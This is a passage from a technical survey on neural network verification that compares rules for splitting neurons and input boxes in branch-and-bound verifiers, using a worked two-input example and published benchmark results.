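Neuron 1 has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with its lower line, α(x₁ + 0.5). Neuron 2 has a negative coefficient and pre-activation limits of −1.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is 0.25x₁ + 0.25. With α = 0 the linear bound is

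m(x) ≥ 3 + 3x₂ − 0.25x₁.

Its minimum is L(B) = −0.25, at (1, −1), so the proof fails. The bound error is 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5. The true margin at (1, −1) is 1.25, so the total slack there is 1.5, all of it from neuron 1. The slack has an effectivity index of 1.5/0.5 = 3 as an estimate of the bound error.

The index is high because the bound and the margin reach their minima at different inputs. The following values, which do not depend on x₂, show how the slack varies with the input.

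| x₁ | Neuron 1, α = 0 | Neuron 1, α = 0.25 | Neuron 2 | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.375 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

With α = 0, the total slack is 1.5 at the bound's minimum but 0 at (−1, −1), where the margin is smallest. Neither value is close to the bound error of 0.5. The dual-weighted residual method does not have this mismatch between two minima, because its estimate concerns the same output for the exact and the approximate solution.

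Whether an attack improves the estimate depends on where it starts. From (1, −1), gradient descent makes no progress, because the margin does not change with x₁ when x₁ is above 0.5. U stays at 1.25 and the index stays at 3. If x₁ starts below 0.5, gradient descent with small steps reaches the true minimum, the bracket becomes exactly 0.5, and the index is 1. An attack from a random starting point would succeed about three times in four.

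### Tightening the bound without a split

A large slack need not mean that the verifier has to split anything. For a general slope α, the bound in the example is

m(x) ≥ 3 + 0.5α + 3x₂ + (α − 0.25)x₁,

and so L(B) = 0.5α − |α − 0.25|. At α = 0.25 the x₁ term disappears and L(B) rises to 0.125, which proves the claim on the whole box. Any α between 1/6 and 1/2 would also work.

The estimate from slack is even less certain here. The linear bound is now 3.125 + 3x₂, which is lowest at x₂ = −1 for every value of x₁. The bound error is 0.125, but the slack at these minimum points ranges from 0.125 to 1.125. The effectivity index can therefore be anything from 1 to 9, depending on which point the program returns.

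Splitting a box gives the verifier two boxes to prove, whereas a better line tightens the bound on the original box. Splitting also brings no benefit unless the verifier recomputes the lines. *GEAR* (2026), a solver for nonlinear optimisation problems that uses the same kind of linear bounds, explains that the minimum of the old bound would otherwise still lie in one of the two halves. In practice, verifiers combine the two. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how they tighten the bounds after each split to limit the growth of the search tree.

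Finite element programs have a similar choice, since they can raise the degree of the polynomials on existing cells instead of cutting the cells. This works best where the solution is smooth. Tuning α is a modest version of this, because it improves the approximation but keeps it a straight line. Ladner and Althoff (2023) raise the degree in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*. Their program first approximates every activation function by a line and computes a set that contains all possible outputs. If this set overlaps the unsafe outputs, the program raises the polynomial degree for some of the neurons and tries again, without splitting the input set.

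Ladner and Althoff score each neuron by multiplying its approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change at that neuron affects the outputs. One version of their program then refines every neuron in the chosen layer whose score is at least a fixed fraction of the highest score. This amounts to the maximum strategy for marking cells in adaptive mesh refinement.

They compared six ways of scoring neurons on random networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped functions, testing ten networks at each of seven depths. With two activation layers, the weighted error produced the tightest output set for only one of the ten networks, while the unweighted error and random scores did so for five. With three to eight activation layers, the weighted error was best for six to ten of the ten networks at each depth. Sensitivity alone was never best. The size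 of an error is therefore a poor guide in a deep network unless the program also accounts for the error's effect on the output.

Refining a whole layer usually gave better results than refining selected neurons, because the amount of computation depends mainly on the highest degree in the layer. On a benchmark in which a network has to stabilise a quadrotor, linear approximations failed, but one round of refinement led to a proof in 296 seconds. The only other tool Ladner and Althoff knew of that could verify this benchmark took 1,533 seconds.

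If the total slack is at least some positive number everywhere in the box, the verifier can also tighten the bound by safely adding that number to L(B). Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, call a linear bound detached if it does not touch the true function anywhere. A bound can be detached even though each neuron's line touches that neuron's true output somewhere, because different lines may touch at different inputs. In the example with α = 0.25, neuron 1 has no slack at x₁ = −0.5 and neuron 2 has none at x₁ = −1 or x₁ = 1, but the total never falls below 0.125. Adding 0.125 to L(B) gives 0.25, the exact minimum. With α = 0, the total slack reaches zero, so there is nothing to add.

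Finding the least total slack over a whole deep network could be as hard as the original problem. DeepMIP, a method by Zelazny and colleagues, therefore treats each layer separately and solves the resulting smaller problems with an exact optimiser. Their experiments used a faster version that solves only one such problem per bound. They tried to prove 3,829 robustness claims about four networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Tuning the slopes alone, in their own implementation of α-CROWN, proved 1,087 claims, and adding the correction raised this to 2,378. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes several neurons jointly, proved 2,183. The correction was the only difference between DeepMIP and the α-CROWN baseline, so it accounts for the gain over that baseline. It also made the program about 5.6 times slower.

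### Dividing the error among neurons

If tightening is not enough, the verifier has to split. For image networks, verifiers usually split neurons instead of boxes, and they need a score to choose which one. Attributing the bound error to individual neurons is one way to get this score.

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, took this approach in their verifier VeriNet. They bound each ReLU between two parallel lines and define its error as the vertical distance between them, u|l|/(u + |l|), where l and u are the lower and upper pre-activation limits. VeriNet carries each error forward through the later layers to the outputs. A neuron's score is the amount by which its error lowers the bound on the correct answer, multiplied by the number of rivals not yet ruled out, plus the amount by which it raises the bounds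 on those rivals. VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest score.

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, which splits neurons layer by layer from the front of the network. On fully connected networks for MNIST, VeriNet was about ten times faster on most of the robust images that required splitting. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images robust at a perturbation size of 5, compared with 37 for Neurify. The two programs differ in other ways, and Henriksen and Lomuscio did not test the score separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the score.

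VeriNet computes its error over the whole interval from l to u, so the error can differ from the slack at the input where the bound fails. In the two-input example, suppose both neurons feed the correct answer's score. VeriNet's lower line for neuron 1 has slope 0.75, which gives a bound of −0.125, reached at (−1, −1). All the slack at that input, 0.375, comes from neuron 1. VeriNet still scores neuron 1 at 0 and neuron 2 at 0.375, because an error lowers the bound on the correct answer only if the neuron has a negative coefficient. With these fixed slopes, splitting neuron 1 would complete the proof, while splitting neuron 2 would leave one branch unproved.

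In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) instead measure the error at x*, the input where the linear bound is lowest. They argue that a wide interval does not always mean a large error. In their illustration, two neurons have equal coefficients. One has limits of −2 and 18 and a pre-activation of 8 at x*, so its upper line is 1 above its true output. The other has limits of −4 and 4, but its pre-activation at x* is 0, so its upper line is 2 above its true output. Splitting the narrower neuron therefore removes twice as much error at x*.

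Their score, the directional relaxation gap, is the slack at x* for neurons with negative coefficients and zero for all others. They ignore the slack of the lower lines because the verifier can adjust those lines' slope α, whereas l and u determine the upper line. In the two-input example with α = 0, both neurons score zero at (1, −1), and tuning α is enough to complete the proof.

Li, Song and Li built the score into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, which uses little computation to estimate the improvement from each split, and FSB, which uses more computation to try out candidate splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches per problem.

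| Network | BaBSR | Directional relaxation gap | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 |

On the Wide network, the new score needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, but a few hard ones raised its mean number of branches well above BaBSR's. FSB had the lowest mean on every network, so the choice of neuron could still be improved.

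In further experiments, two changes to the score each increased the mean number of branches. On the Wide network, measuring the gap at the centre of the input region instead of at x* raised the mean from 52,884 to 79,847. On the Deep network, replacing the coefficients Aᵢ with the network's own gradient at x* raised it from 8 to 310,939. A ReLU that is off at x* has a gradient of zero, so the modified score leaves it out even if its line makes the bound much looser. Ladner and Althoff could use ordinary derivatives in their tests, probably because the slope of a sigmoid is never exactly zero.

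Including the slack of the lower lines also made the search worse. On the problems that both versions solved, the Base network averaged 43,855 branches with all the slack and 578 with the upper lines only. The complete slack therefore measures the present error correctly but is a poor guide to splitting, since some of that error will disappear when the verifier retunes the slopes after a split. However, ignoring the slack of the lower lines can leave no guidance at all. If the constant in the two-input example were 3.1 instead of 3.25, the smallest margin would be 0.1, but the best slope would give only L(B) = −0.025. Both neurons would still score zero at (−1, −1), the minimum point that their formula selects, although splitting either one and retuning α would complete the proof.

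Measuring errors at the relaxation's own solution comes from an older field, global optimisation. *Learning for Spatial Branching* (2022) traces it to work by Sherali and Tuncbilek in 1992. A solver replaces nonlinear terms with linear ones, solves the easier problem, and checks how much the solution violates the original relations. It then splits the range of the variable with the largest violation. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2021) describes a widely used solver that uses these violations as a proxy for the relaxation's error.

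One rule in *Learning in Spatial Branching* (2024) weights the violations by shadow prices, which measure how much the optimum would change if a constraint were slightly relaxed. This weighting is close to multiplying a neuron's distance from its line by |Aᵢ|. *Learning for Spatial Branching* compared several rules of this kind and found none that was best on every problem set.

### Errors in the pre-activation limits

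All these scores take the pre-activation limits l and u as given, but in a deep network the limits for later layers can be loose too. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation really ranges from 0 to 2, but loose bounds on earlier layers give limits of −1 and 2. The neuron is always on and needs no approximation, yet the verifier gives it an upper line of 2(z + 1)/3, which is 2/3 too high at z = 0. The slack identity still holds exactly, but it assigns this error to the later neuron even though the cause is in earlier layers. Splitting the later neuron would be wasteful because no input turns it off. Finite element indicators can misplace errors in a similar way.

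In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021) distinguish two effects of splitting a neuron. The direct effect is to remove that neuron's own error. The indirect effect is to tighten the bounds on later neurons, which reduces their errors too. VeriNet's score covers only the direct effect. DeepSplit estimates the fraction of each later neuron's error that the split would remove, multiplies it by that neuron's own score, and adds the results to the direct score.

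On 75 problems for a two-layer MNIST network, DeepSplit needed 8,643 branches on average. With the direct score alone it needed 174,040, about 20 times as many, and took 13.6 times as long. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives a small example of the same effect. Splitting one neuron tightens the later bounds enough to complete the proof, so a second neuron that also has a relaxation error doesn't need to be split.

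A verifier that splits boxes must score each input instead of each neuron. An input has no activation function and so no slack, which means a cut along an input axis can reduce the bound error only by changing the neurons' limits and lines. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) argues that neither the width of an input's interval nor the network's gradient is a good estimate of the error the input causes. It scores each input by combining that input's effects on the bounds of all the neurons that may still switch within the box.

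## Choosing the direction of the cut

To split a box, a verifier has to choose which side to cut. Halving every side at once produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes in d dimensions, which is 4 in a plane, 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Verifiers therefore halve one side at a time. Cutting every side once still produces 2ᵈ boxes if none pass along the way, so this method produces fewer boxes only when some pass early or some sides never need a cut.

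The direction of the cut matters less in most mesh refinement than in verification. Meshes usually have two or three dimensions, and the constants in the error estimates depend on the smallest angle of the triangles, so programs choose cuts that keep the triangles from becoming thin. A certified lower bound is valid on any box, however thin, so a verifier can cut the same side repeatedly. The theory of adaptive meshes gives little direct help in choosing a direction, because its indicators rank cells and not the directions within a cell. But it does suggest that a good rule should give each cut a score that reflects how much error the cut would remove.

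### Longest edge

The simplest rule is to cut the widest side at its midpoint. This requires no calculation, and repeating it eventually makes every side as short as needed. Xiang and colleagues showed that sufficiently small boxes are certain to pass, so the loop is guaranteed to finish if the smallest margin is positive.

The longest-edge rule does not depend on the network, so it measures neither bound error nor sensitivity. This can be very wasteful. Suppose a box has five equal sides, only one of them affects the bound error, and the proof needs three cuts of that side. Cutting only that side gives 8 boxes. Longest edge cuts the sides in turn, so the third useful cut comes between the 11th and the 15th level of splitting. If no box passes before then, there will be between 2,048 and 32,768 boxes.

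The longest-edge rule also depends on the units of the inputs. In an ACAS Xu encounter, the distance can range from 0 to 60,760 feet and an angle from −π to π radians. In these units, the rule would cut the distance 14 times before cutting the angle once. The inputs therefore need a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the cuts.

### Scores based on sensitivity

α,β-CROWN also offers a rule that Li and colleagues call smart branching. The verifier has already computed the linear bound a·x + b for the box, so it can cut the side with the largest value of

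|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the box along input i. Changing the units of an input does not affect this score, because the coefficient shrinks by the same factor as the width grows.

If the verifier keeps the old linear bound after the cut, the half that contains the bound's lowest point keeps the value L(B), and the bound on the other half rises by half the score. Smart branching's score therefore measures only how much the cut helps the half with the higher bound. The half with the lower bound improves only if the cut changes the lines that replace the neurons.

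ReluVal, the verifier of Wang and colleagues, uses gradients instead. It bisects the input range that most influences the output. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, write the score as

sᵢ = Uᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where Uᵢ is an upper bound on the size of the network's slope along input i anywhere in the box. The program gets Uᵢ by working backward through the network and allowing each undecided ReLU a slope of either 0 or 1. The score sᵢ is called the smear value, a term from interval methods for solving equations and optimisation problems, which also work by splitting boxes. A standard bound in that field starts from the value at the centre c:

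m(x) ≥ m(c) − ½(s₁ + s₂ + …).

Each smear value is thus twice the amount that one input subtracts from this bound.

Smart branching and smear both measure sensitivity. Smart branching uses the slope of the linear bound, while smear uses the steepest slope the network itself might have.

Sensitivity can be a good guide when the bounds come from interval arithmetic. In the drone controller of Wang and colleagues, the output is x + 2y and the ranges of x and y have widths 2 and 4. The smear values are 2 for x and 8 for y, so the rule cuts y, and that cut proves the requirement. The rule works here because interval arithmetic loses precision even on a linear function, and loses more when the inputs are wide. The computed output range is 12 units too wide. x accounts for 4 of those units and y for 8, so the smear values rank the inputs correctly.

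Linear relaxation has no error on a linear function, so a steep slope does not by itself make the bounds loose. Finite elements that are linear on each cell also represent a steep straight line exactly, and their error comes from curvature. A mesh program that refined wherever the solution was steepest could put most of its cells where there was no error.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues make a similar objection to smear. The bound Uᵢ may be far above any slope the network has, and even if the network reaches that slope, it may do so only in a tiny part of the box. More fundamentally, they point out that the looseness comes from the relaxed ReLUs, so a rule for choosing cuts should use information about those neurons.

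### Scores based on the relaxation

Their own method estimates how each possible cut would change the pre-activation limits of every neuron. They compute these limits by linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The solver also returns a shadow price for each constraint, the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves. The sides of the box are among the constraints, so for the first layer these prices directly give the effect of moving a side. For later layers, the program combines the prices with the rates already found for earlier layers.

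Halving a box amounts to moving one of its faces to the centre. The program multiplies each rate by the distance moved to predict new limits lⱼ′ and uⱼ′ for every neuron j. It then computes

sum over all neurons of max(0, uⱼ′) · |min(0, lⱼ′)|

and cuts the side for which this sum is smallest. A neuron that can no longer switch contributes zero. For any other neuron, the product is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line, so the sum measures how loose the relaxation would be after the cut.

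This is closer to bound error than sensitivity is, but it weights every neuron equally, whether or not the neuron affects the margin. Ladner and Althoff found that unweighted errors were a poor guide in deeper networks. Multiplying each term by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the final bound, |Aⱼ|, would bring the sum closer to an estimate of the bound error. The predictions are also linear extrapolations, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as halving a side.

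A more direct method is to try every cut. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, try cutting the box along each input in turn and compute a quick lower bound on both halves. They then choose the cut for which the smaller of the two bounds is highest. Their name for this is also smart branching, but it differs from the coefficient score in α,β-CROWN, so their results are evidence only for trying every cut.

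A trial split measures the reduction in bound error. The smallest true margin over the two halves is the same as over the original box, so if the lower of their two bounds is 0.1 higher than the original bound, the bound error has fallen by 0.1. The verifier can compute this without knowing the true margin, much as Berger and Oliger estimate an error by comparing two numerical solutions. However, the quick bounds used in trials may not rank the cuts in the same order as the tighter bounds that the verifier computes afterwards. A trial also tests only one cut, so if the worse half's bound cannot improve until the verifier has made two cuts, no trial shows a gain.

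### The rules on the example network

The two-input network from the discussion of slack separates these rules clearly. Its margin is

m(x) = 3.25 + 3x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Keeping the lower slope at α = 0 throughout, with the linear bound 3 + 3x₂ − 0.25x₁ on the whole box, isolates the effect of the cuts. The table gives each rule's initial scores and the work it needs to complete the proof, counting the original box.

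| Rule | What it measures | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Splits | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | Width | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 5 |
| Smart branching | Sensitivity of the linear bound | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Smear | Sensitivity of the margin | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Shadow prices (lowest score wins) | Looseness of the neurons | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Trial splits | Lower bound on the worse half | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 3 |

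Smart branching first cuts x₂ at 0. The upper half passes with a bound of 2.75, but the lower half still has a bound of −0.25, because the linear bound is lowest at x₂ = −1. The score of x₂ in this half is 3, so the verifier cuts x₂ again at −0.5, then at −0.75 and −0.875. Each time, the upper part passes and the lower part does not. By then the score of x₂ has fallen to 0.375, so the verifier cuts x₁ at 0. The last two boxes have bounds of 0.25 and 0.75, which completes the proof.

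Cutting x₁ first gives the same two bounds after a single split. The slack depends only on x₁, so cutting x₂ cannot change the neurons' limits or their lines. The longest-edge rule does well only because the box is square. It needs one split if it breaks the initial tie in favour of x₁, and two if it starts with x₂.

This example was built to show the failure, by giving one input a large linear effect and the other all of the nonlinearity. In a real network, an input that strongly affects the margin will often strongly affect the neurons too, in which case sensitivity and bound error lead to the same cut.

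Even here, smart branching wastes less work than it could, because each cut of x₂ lets the verifier prove half of the remaining region safe. The verifier has therefore proved 15/16 of the original box safe before it first cuts x₁. If the coefficient of x₂ were 300 instead of 3, with the constant raised to keep the smallest margin at 0.25, the verifier would make 11 such cuts instead of 4. A useless cut wastes much more work when it leaves both halves unproved, because the verifier then has to do all the later work twice.

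Another ReluVal technique would avoid the problem. If the output always rises or always falls as an input increases, ReluVal evaluates only the ends of that input's range and never splits it. In the example, the margin always rises with x₂, so its minimum is at x₂ = −1. The verifier can fix x₂ there, leaving only x₁ to cut.

Tuning the slopes can make smart branching worse. In the earlier variant with a constant of 3.1, even the best slope fails to prove the claim. The linear bound at that slope is 2.975 + 3x₂, so x₁ scores zero however wide its range is. Each cut of x₂ leaves a lower part with the same neuron limits, the same best slope and the same failing bound, so with exact tuning the verifier would cut x₂ forever. A single cut at x₁ = 0 would prove the claim, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.6 after retuning.

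Gradient ascent finds the best slope only approximately, so x₁ would usually have a tiny nonzero score and the verifier would eventually cut it. A verifier could also replace very small coefficients with a fixed minimum, so that it eventually cuts every wide side. Without such a safeguard, smart branching lacks longest edge's guarantee of finishing.

### Measured comparisons

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared shadow prices with smear on the ten ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of three hours per network. The table shows seven of these properties. A time ratio below 1 means shadow prices were faster.

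| Property | Boxes with smear | Boxes with shadow prices | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 464 | 164 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 491 | 369 | 0.877 |
| 8 | 95 | 245 | 1.215 |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 0.771 |

On property 6, shadow prices completed the proof with 1,210 boxes, while smear ran out of time after 1,808. Both methods ran out of time on property 7. On property 2, which is false for most of the networks, shadow prices found counterexamples for 32 of 34 networks and smear for 30.

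The improvement was large only on property 3. On the other proofs that both methods completed, shadow prices reduced the running time by 8% to 23%. They added little computation, because the solver returns them along with the limits. Shadow prices did worse on property 8, which is false for the one network tested. The time it takes to find a counterexample depends heavily on which half the program explores first, so this one case is weak evidence about how to choose the direction.

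Bunel and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared trial splits with longest edge. The two versions of their program differed only in how they chose the cut, so the comparison isolates the effect of that choice. On a subset of 20 properties from their ACAS Xu benchmark, trial splits reduced the number of boxes by about a factor of ten. The version with trial splits solved 98.4% of the benchmark's 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours.

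The trials hardly affected the time per box, which averaged 1.81 seconds with trial splits and 2.11 seconds with longest edge. Most of that time went into linear programs, and the trial bounds were quick by comparison. Trial bounds take up a larger share of the time in a verifier that bounds tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If a trial bound takes as long as an ordinary one, a split with five inputs requires ten bounds instead of two, so trial splits save time only if they reduce the number of splits by more than a factor of five. A tenfold reduction would be enough, but the 13% reduction that shadow prices achieved on property 1 would not.

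The coefficient score has the advantage of needing no further passes, since the verifier gets the coefficients a while computing the bound. Li and colleagues say they often prefer it to longest edge in practice, but that it does not always bring an improvement.

Comparisons between whole programs are less informative about the choice of cut. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and within 4 hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not resolved after more than 5 days. But ReluVal also used a different bounding method and ran in parallel, so its speed does not show how much the smear rule contributed.

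### Cutting something other than an input

Akinwande and colleagues study systems in which a network repeatedly observes the state of a vehicle and chooses an action. Their program can split the range of a state variable at a later time step as well as at the start. It scores each possible split by the size of the gradient of the final bound, again a measure of sensitivity.

They compared this with splitting only the initial state, and stopped both versions after 96 boxes. The table gives the volume of the computed set of final states, where a smaller volume means a tighter result.

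| Benchmark | Initial state only: volume | Time (s) | Later states too: volume | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.1 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 |
| Attitude control | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 |

Splitting later states reduced the volume by 27% and 40%, but took 25% and 15% longer. The experiment fixed the number of boxes, not the running time, so the version that split only the initial state could have made more cuts if given equal time. The experiment shows that the best place to cut may not be an input, but it does not compare rules for choosing among inputs.

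For images, even a good rule for choosing which input to cut is usually not enough. A robustness region typically allows every pixel the same change, so the longest-edge rule would cut each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image once before cutting any pixel twice. Trial splits would need 1,568 quick bounds, two per pixel, to choose a single cut. When Bunel and colleagues tested trial splits on MNIST networks, they solved some of the easier problems but did much worse than a general-purpose optimiser. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only neuron splits for this reason.

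Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends on more than the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues found little difference on ACAS Xu between splitting the longest edge and a simple rule for splitting neurons. They also built a set of small networks with 5 to 25 inputs, in which the neurons within each layer were highly correlated. On these networks, both of their input-splitting methods did worse than all the others. Fixing one neuron in such a network can largely determine what many others do.

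Recent research on choosing splits has concentrated on neurons. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend trial splits to two levels. They simulate splitting a neuron, then simulate another split in each resulting branch, and score the outcome in a way that favours splits that make progress on both sides. This requires a lot of computation, so they consider only 10 or 15 candidate neurons and use the method only near the start of the search, where each choice affects the most later work.

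In α,β-CROWN, lookahead sped up proofs that required splitting by an average of 15% to 24% compared with FSB, which looks one split ahead. In Marabou, a verifier based on a different kind of solver, it raised the number of solved problems on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. But it can waste time on easy problems. One took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, although a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538. A similar method for boxes with only five inputs could try every side without a shortlist.

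Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, train a program by reinforcement learning to choose which neuron to split and which of its two states to explore first. It begins by imitating existing rules, then learns from its own searches. Its penalty for a choice is the number of splits that follow, divided by the largest number that could have followed. The program therefore learns to predict the remaining work without estimating sensitivity or bound error.

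The learned rule was trained for about two hours on roughly 5% of a set of ACAS Xu problems and tested on the rest. With a limit of one hour per problem, it left 23 of 170 unsolved, compared with 25 for BaBSR, the fixed rule that left the fewest unsolved. It took 693 seconds on average, about 10% less than the fastest fixed rule. The method suits cases where a verifier has to answer many questions about the same network, because the time saved on them can then make up for the training time.

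## Choosing which box to refine next

In the marking step of adaptive mesh refinement, the program ranks the cells by their indicators and refines only some of them before it solves again. A verifier similarly chooses which box to refine next when several have failed. If the claim is true, this choice usually doesn't affect how many boxes the proof needs. It matters if the claim is false, or if the aim is the tightest possible bound on an output instead of a yes-or-no answer.

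### Why the order rarely matters for a true claim

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The claim is true, so no counterexample can end the search early.
2. The proof is complete only when every box has passed, so the verifier must split every box that fails.
3. Whether a box passes, and where the verifier cuts it if it fails, depend only on the box.
4. Therefore the verifier visits the same boxes in any order.

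The conclusion follows by induction. Whatever the order, the verifier starts with the whole region. If it reaches a certain box under two orders, it computes the same bound for that box both times. It then either discards the box both times, or makes the same cut both times and eventually reaches the same two halves.

*Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this for integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Their solvers also use branch and bound. The theorem applies when a problem has no feasible solution, which corresponds to a claim with no counterexample. It lets the choice of cut depend on the earlier cuts that led to the box, so a verifier may, for example, start tuning its slopes from the parent box's values. Longest edge, smart branching, smear, shadow prices and trial splits all choose cuts in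 a way the theorem allows.

A verifier has to split every failed box eventually, whereas a finite element program can stop while many cells are still coarse. Refining one cell also changes the computed solution elsewhere, but splitting one box does not change the verifier's bounds for the others. If eight boxes have failed and the verifier uses Dörfler marking to split only two of them, it still has to split the other six later.

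Ranking boxes by bound error would also be misleading. A box with a certified bound of 0.1 and a true minimum of 5 has a bound error of 4.9 but needs no more work. A box with a bound of −0.01 and a true minimum of 0.01 has an error of only 0.02, but the verifier has to split it.

Splitting a box only if it fails does save work, as in the specification-guided algorithm of Xiang and colleagues. On the random network, that algorithm used 4,095 boxes and took 21.45 seconds, while the uniform grid used 111,556 boxes and took 294.37 seconds. The number of boxes fell by a factor of 27 but the time only by a factor of 14, so each box took about twice as long.

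On another problem, the algorithm may have saved very little. Xiang and colleagues proved that changing a 3 by 3 patch of pixels in the corner of a digit image could not change the network's answer. The proof took 512 bisections, one more than it takes to halve all nine pixel ranges in every combination.

The order in which boxes are refined can greatly change how many the verifier has to store at once, although it does not change the total number. Suppose every box fails until the 20th level of splitting. A depth-first search, which always continues with the newest box, never has more than 21 boxes on its list. A breadth-first search, which finishes each level before starting the next, has to store 1,048,576. Benadé and Hooker (2019), in *Optimization Bounds from the Branching Dual*, consider breadth-first search impractical for this reason. But a graphics processor is efficient only if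 it has many boxes to bound at once, so a strict depth-first search would leave most of it idle. One compromise is to take large batches from the end of the list.

### Time limits, shared conflicts and global rules

A time limit makes the order important only if a partial result is useful. If the whole set of boxes takes longer than the limit, the result is inconclusive whatever the order, but the order affects how much of the region the verifier has proved safe by then.

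The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues limits the size of boxes by returning "Uncertain" as soon as it reaches a failed box narrower than a chosen tolerance. If such a box exists, the order in which the algorithm refines boxes determines how much work it does before it stops.

Another possible exception is a verifier that reuses what it learned in one box on others. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The verifier first tries to settle a box by splitting neurons, with a limit of 5 seconds. If time runs out, it halves the widest side of the box and tries each half with a limit 1.5 times as long. During each attempt, it records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that no counterexample in the box can produce.

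A conflict found in one box also holds in any smaller box inside it, because the smaller box contains no new inputs, so both halves of a box can inherit its conflicts. A conflict found in one half may not hold in the other, so the program does not share conflicts between halves. Because the program always tries a box before its halves, each half inherits the same conflicts whatever order the program processes boxes in, except for differences in how far an attempt gets before its time limit.

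Elsaleh and colleagues tested inheriting conflicts on 491 problems that required input splitting. The problems came from training a network to certify the safety of a spacecraft docking controller. Inheritance reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and the program solved all 491 problems instead of 489. Reusing information can thus save a lot of work without making the order of the boxes important.

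However, the order can matter in the search over neurons. A conflict that involves only a few of the neurons fixed so far may also rule out combinations in other branches. The sooner the program finds such a conflict, the more branches it can skip.

Rules that use global information are a clearer exception. Pseudo-cost branching, which is common in integer programming, scores a variable by how much the bound improved after earlier splits on it, anywhere in the tree. Balcan and colleagues point out that their condition excludes this rule. A verifier could keep a similar record for each input. The order in which it refined boxes would then determine which records were available at each cut, which could change the cuts and the number of boxes.

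### When the claim is false

A single counterexample refutes a claim, so a verifier that starts with the right box can finish almost immediately. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, developed a program called Oliva that tries to do this. Oliva splits neurons, so its subproblems are combinations of neuron states instead of boxes, but the same method could rank boxes. The score of an unproved subproblem is

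λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · L/L_min,

where depth is the number of splits that led to it, K is the number of neurons in the network, L is its certified lower bound, and L_min is the lowest such bound. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.5.

A very negative bound suggests that the true minimum may be negative too. Depth is included because each split tightens the relaxation, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm. Depth is therefore a rough stand-in for bound error. The smallest true margin equals the certified bound plus the bound error, so a verifier with an error estimator could rank subproblems by their estimated minimum. If the estimate is the total slack at the input where the linear bound is lowest, the sum is the true margin at that input, and the verifier would explore the subproblem with the lowest margin found so far.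 Zhang and colleagues did not test this variant.

Oliva has two versions. The greedy version starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the branch with the higher score until it reaches a subproblem that it has not yet split. The other uses simulated annealing, a search method that makes some random choices at first and fewer as it goes on. The random choices give the program a chance to recover if the scores are misleading.

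Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a baseline that used the same bounds and rule for choosing neurons, but processed subproblems in the order it created them. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of processing order. The table shows how many of 690 robustness problems each program solved within 1,000 seconds.

| Network | Problems | Baseline | Greedy | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
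| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
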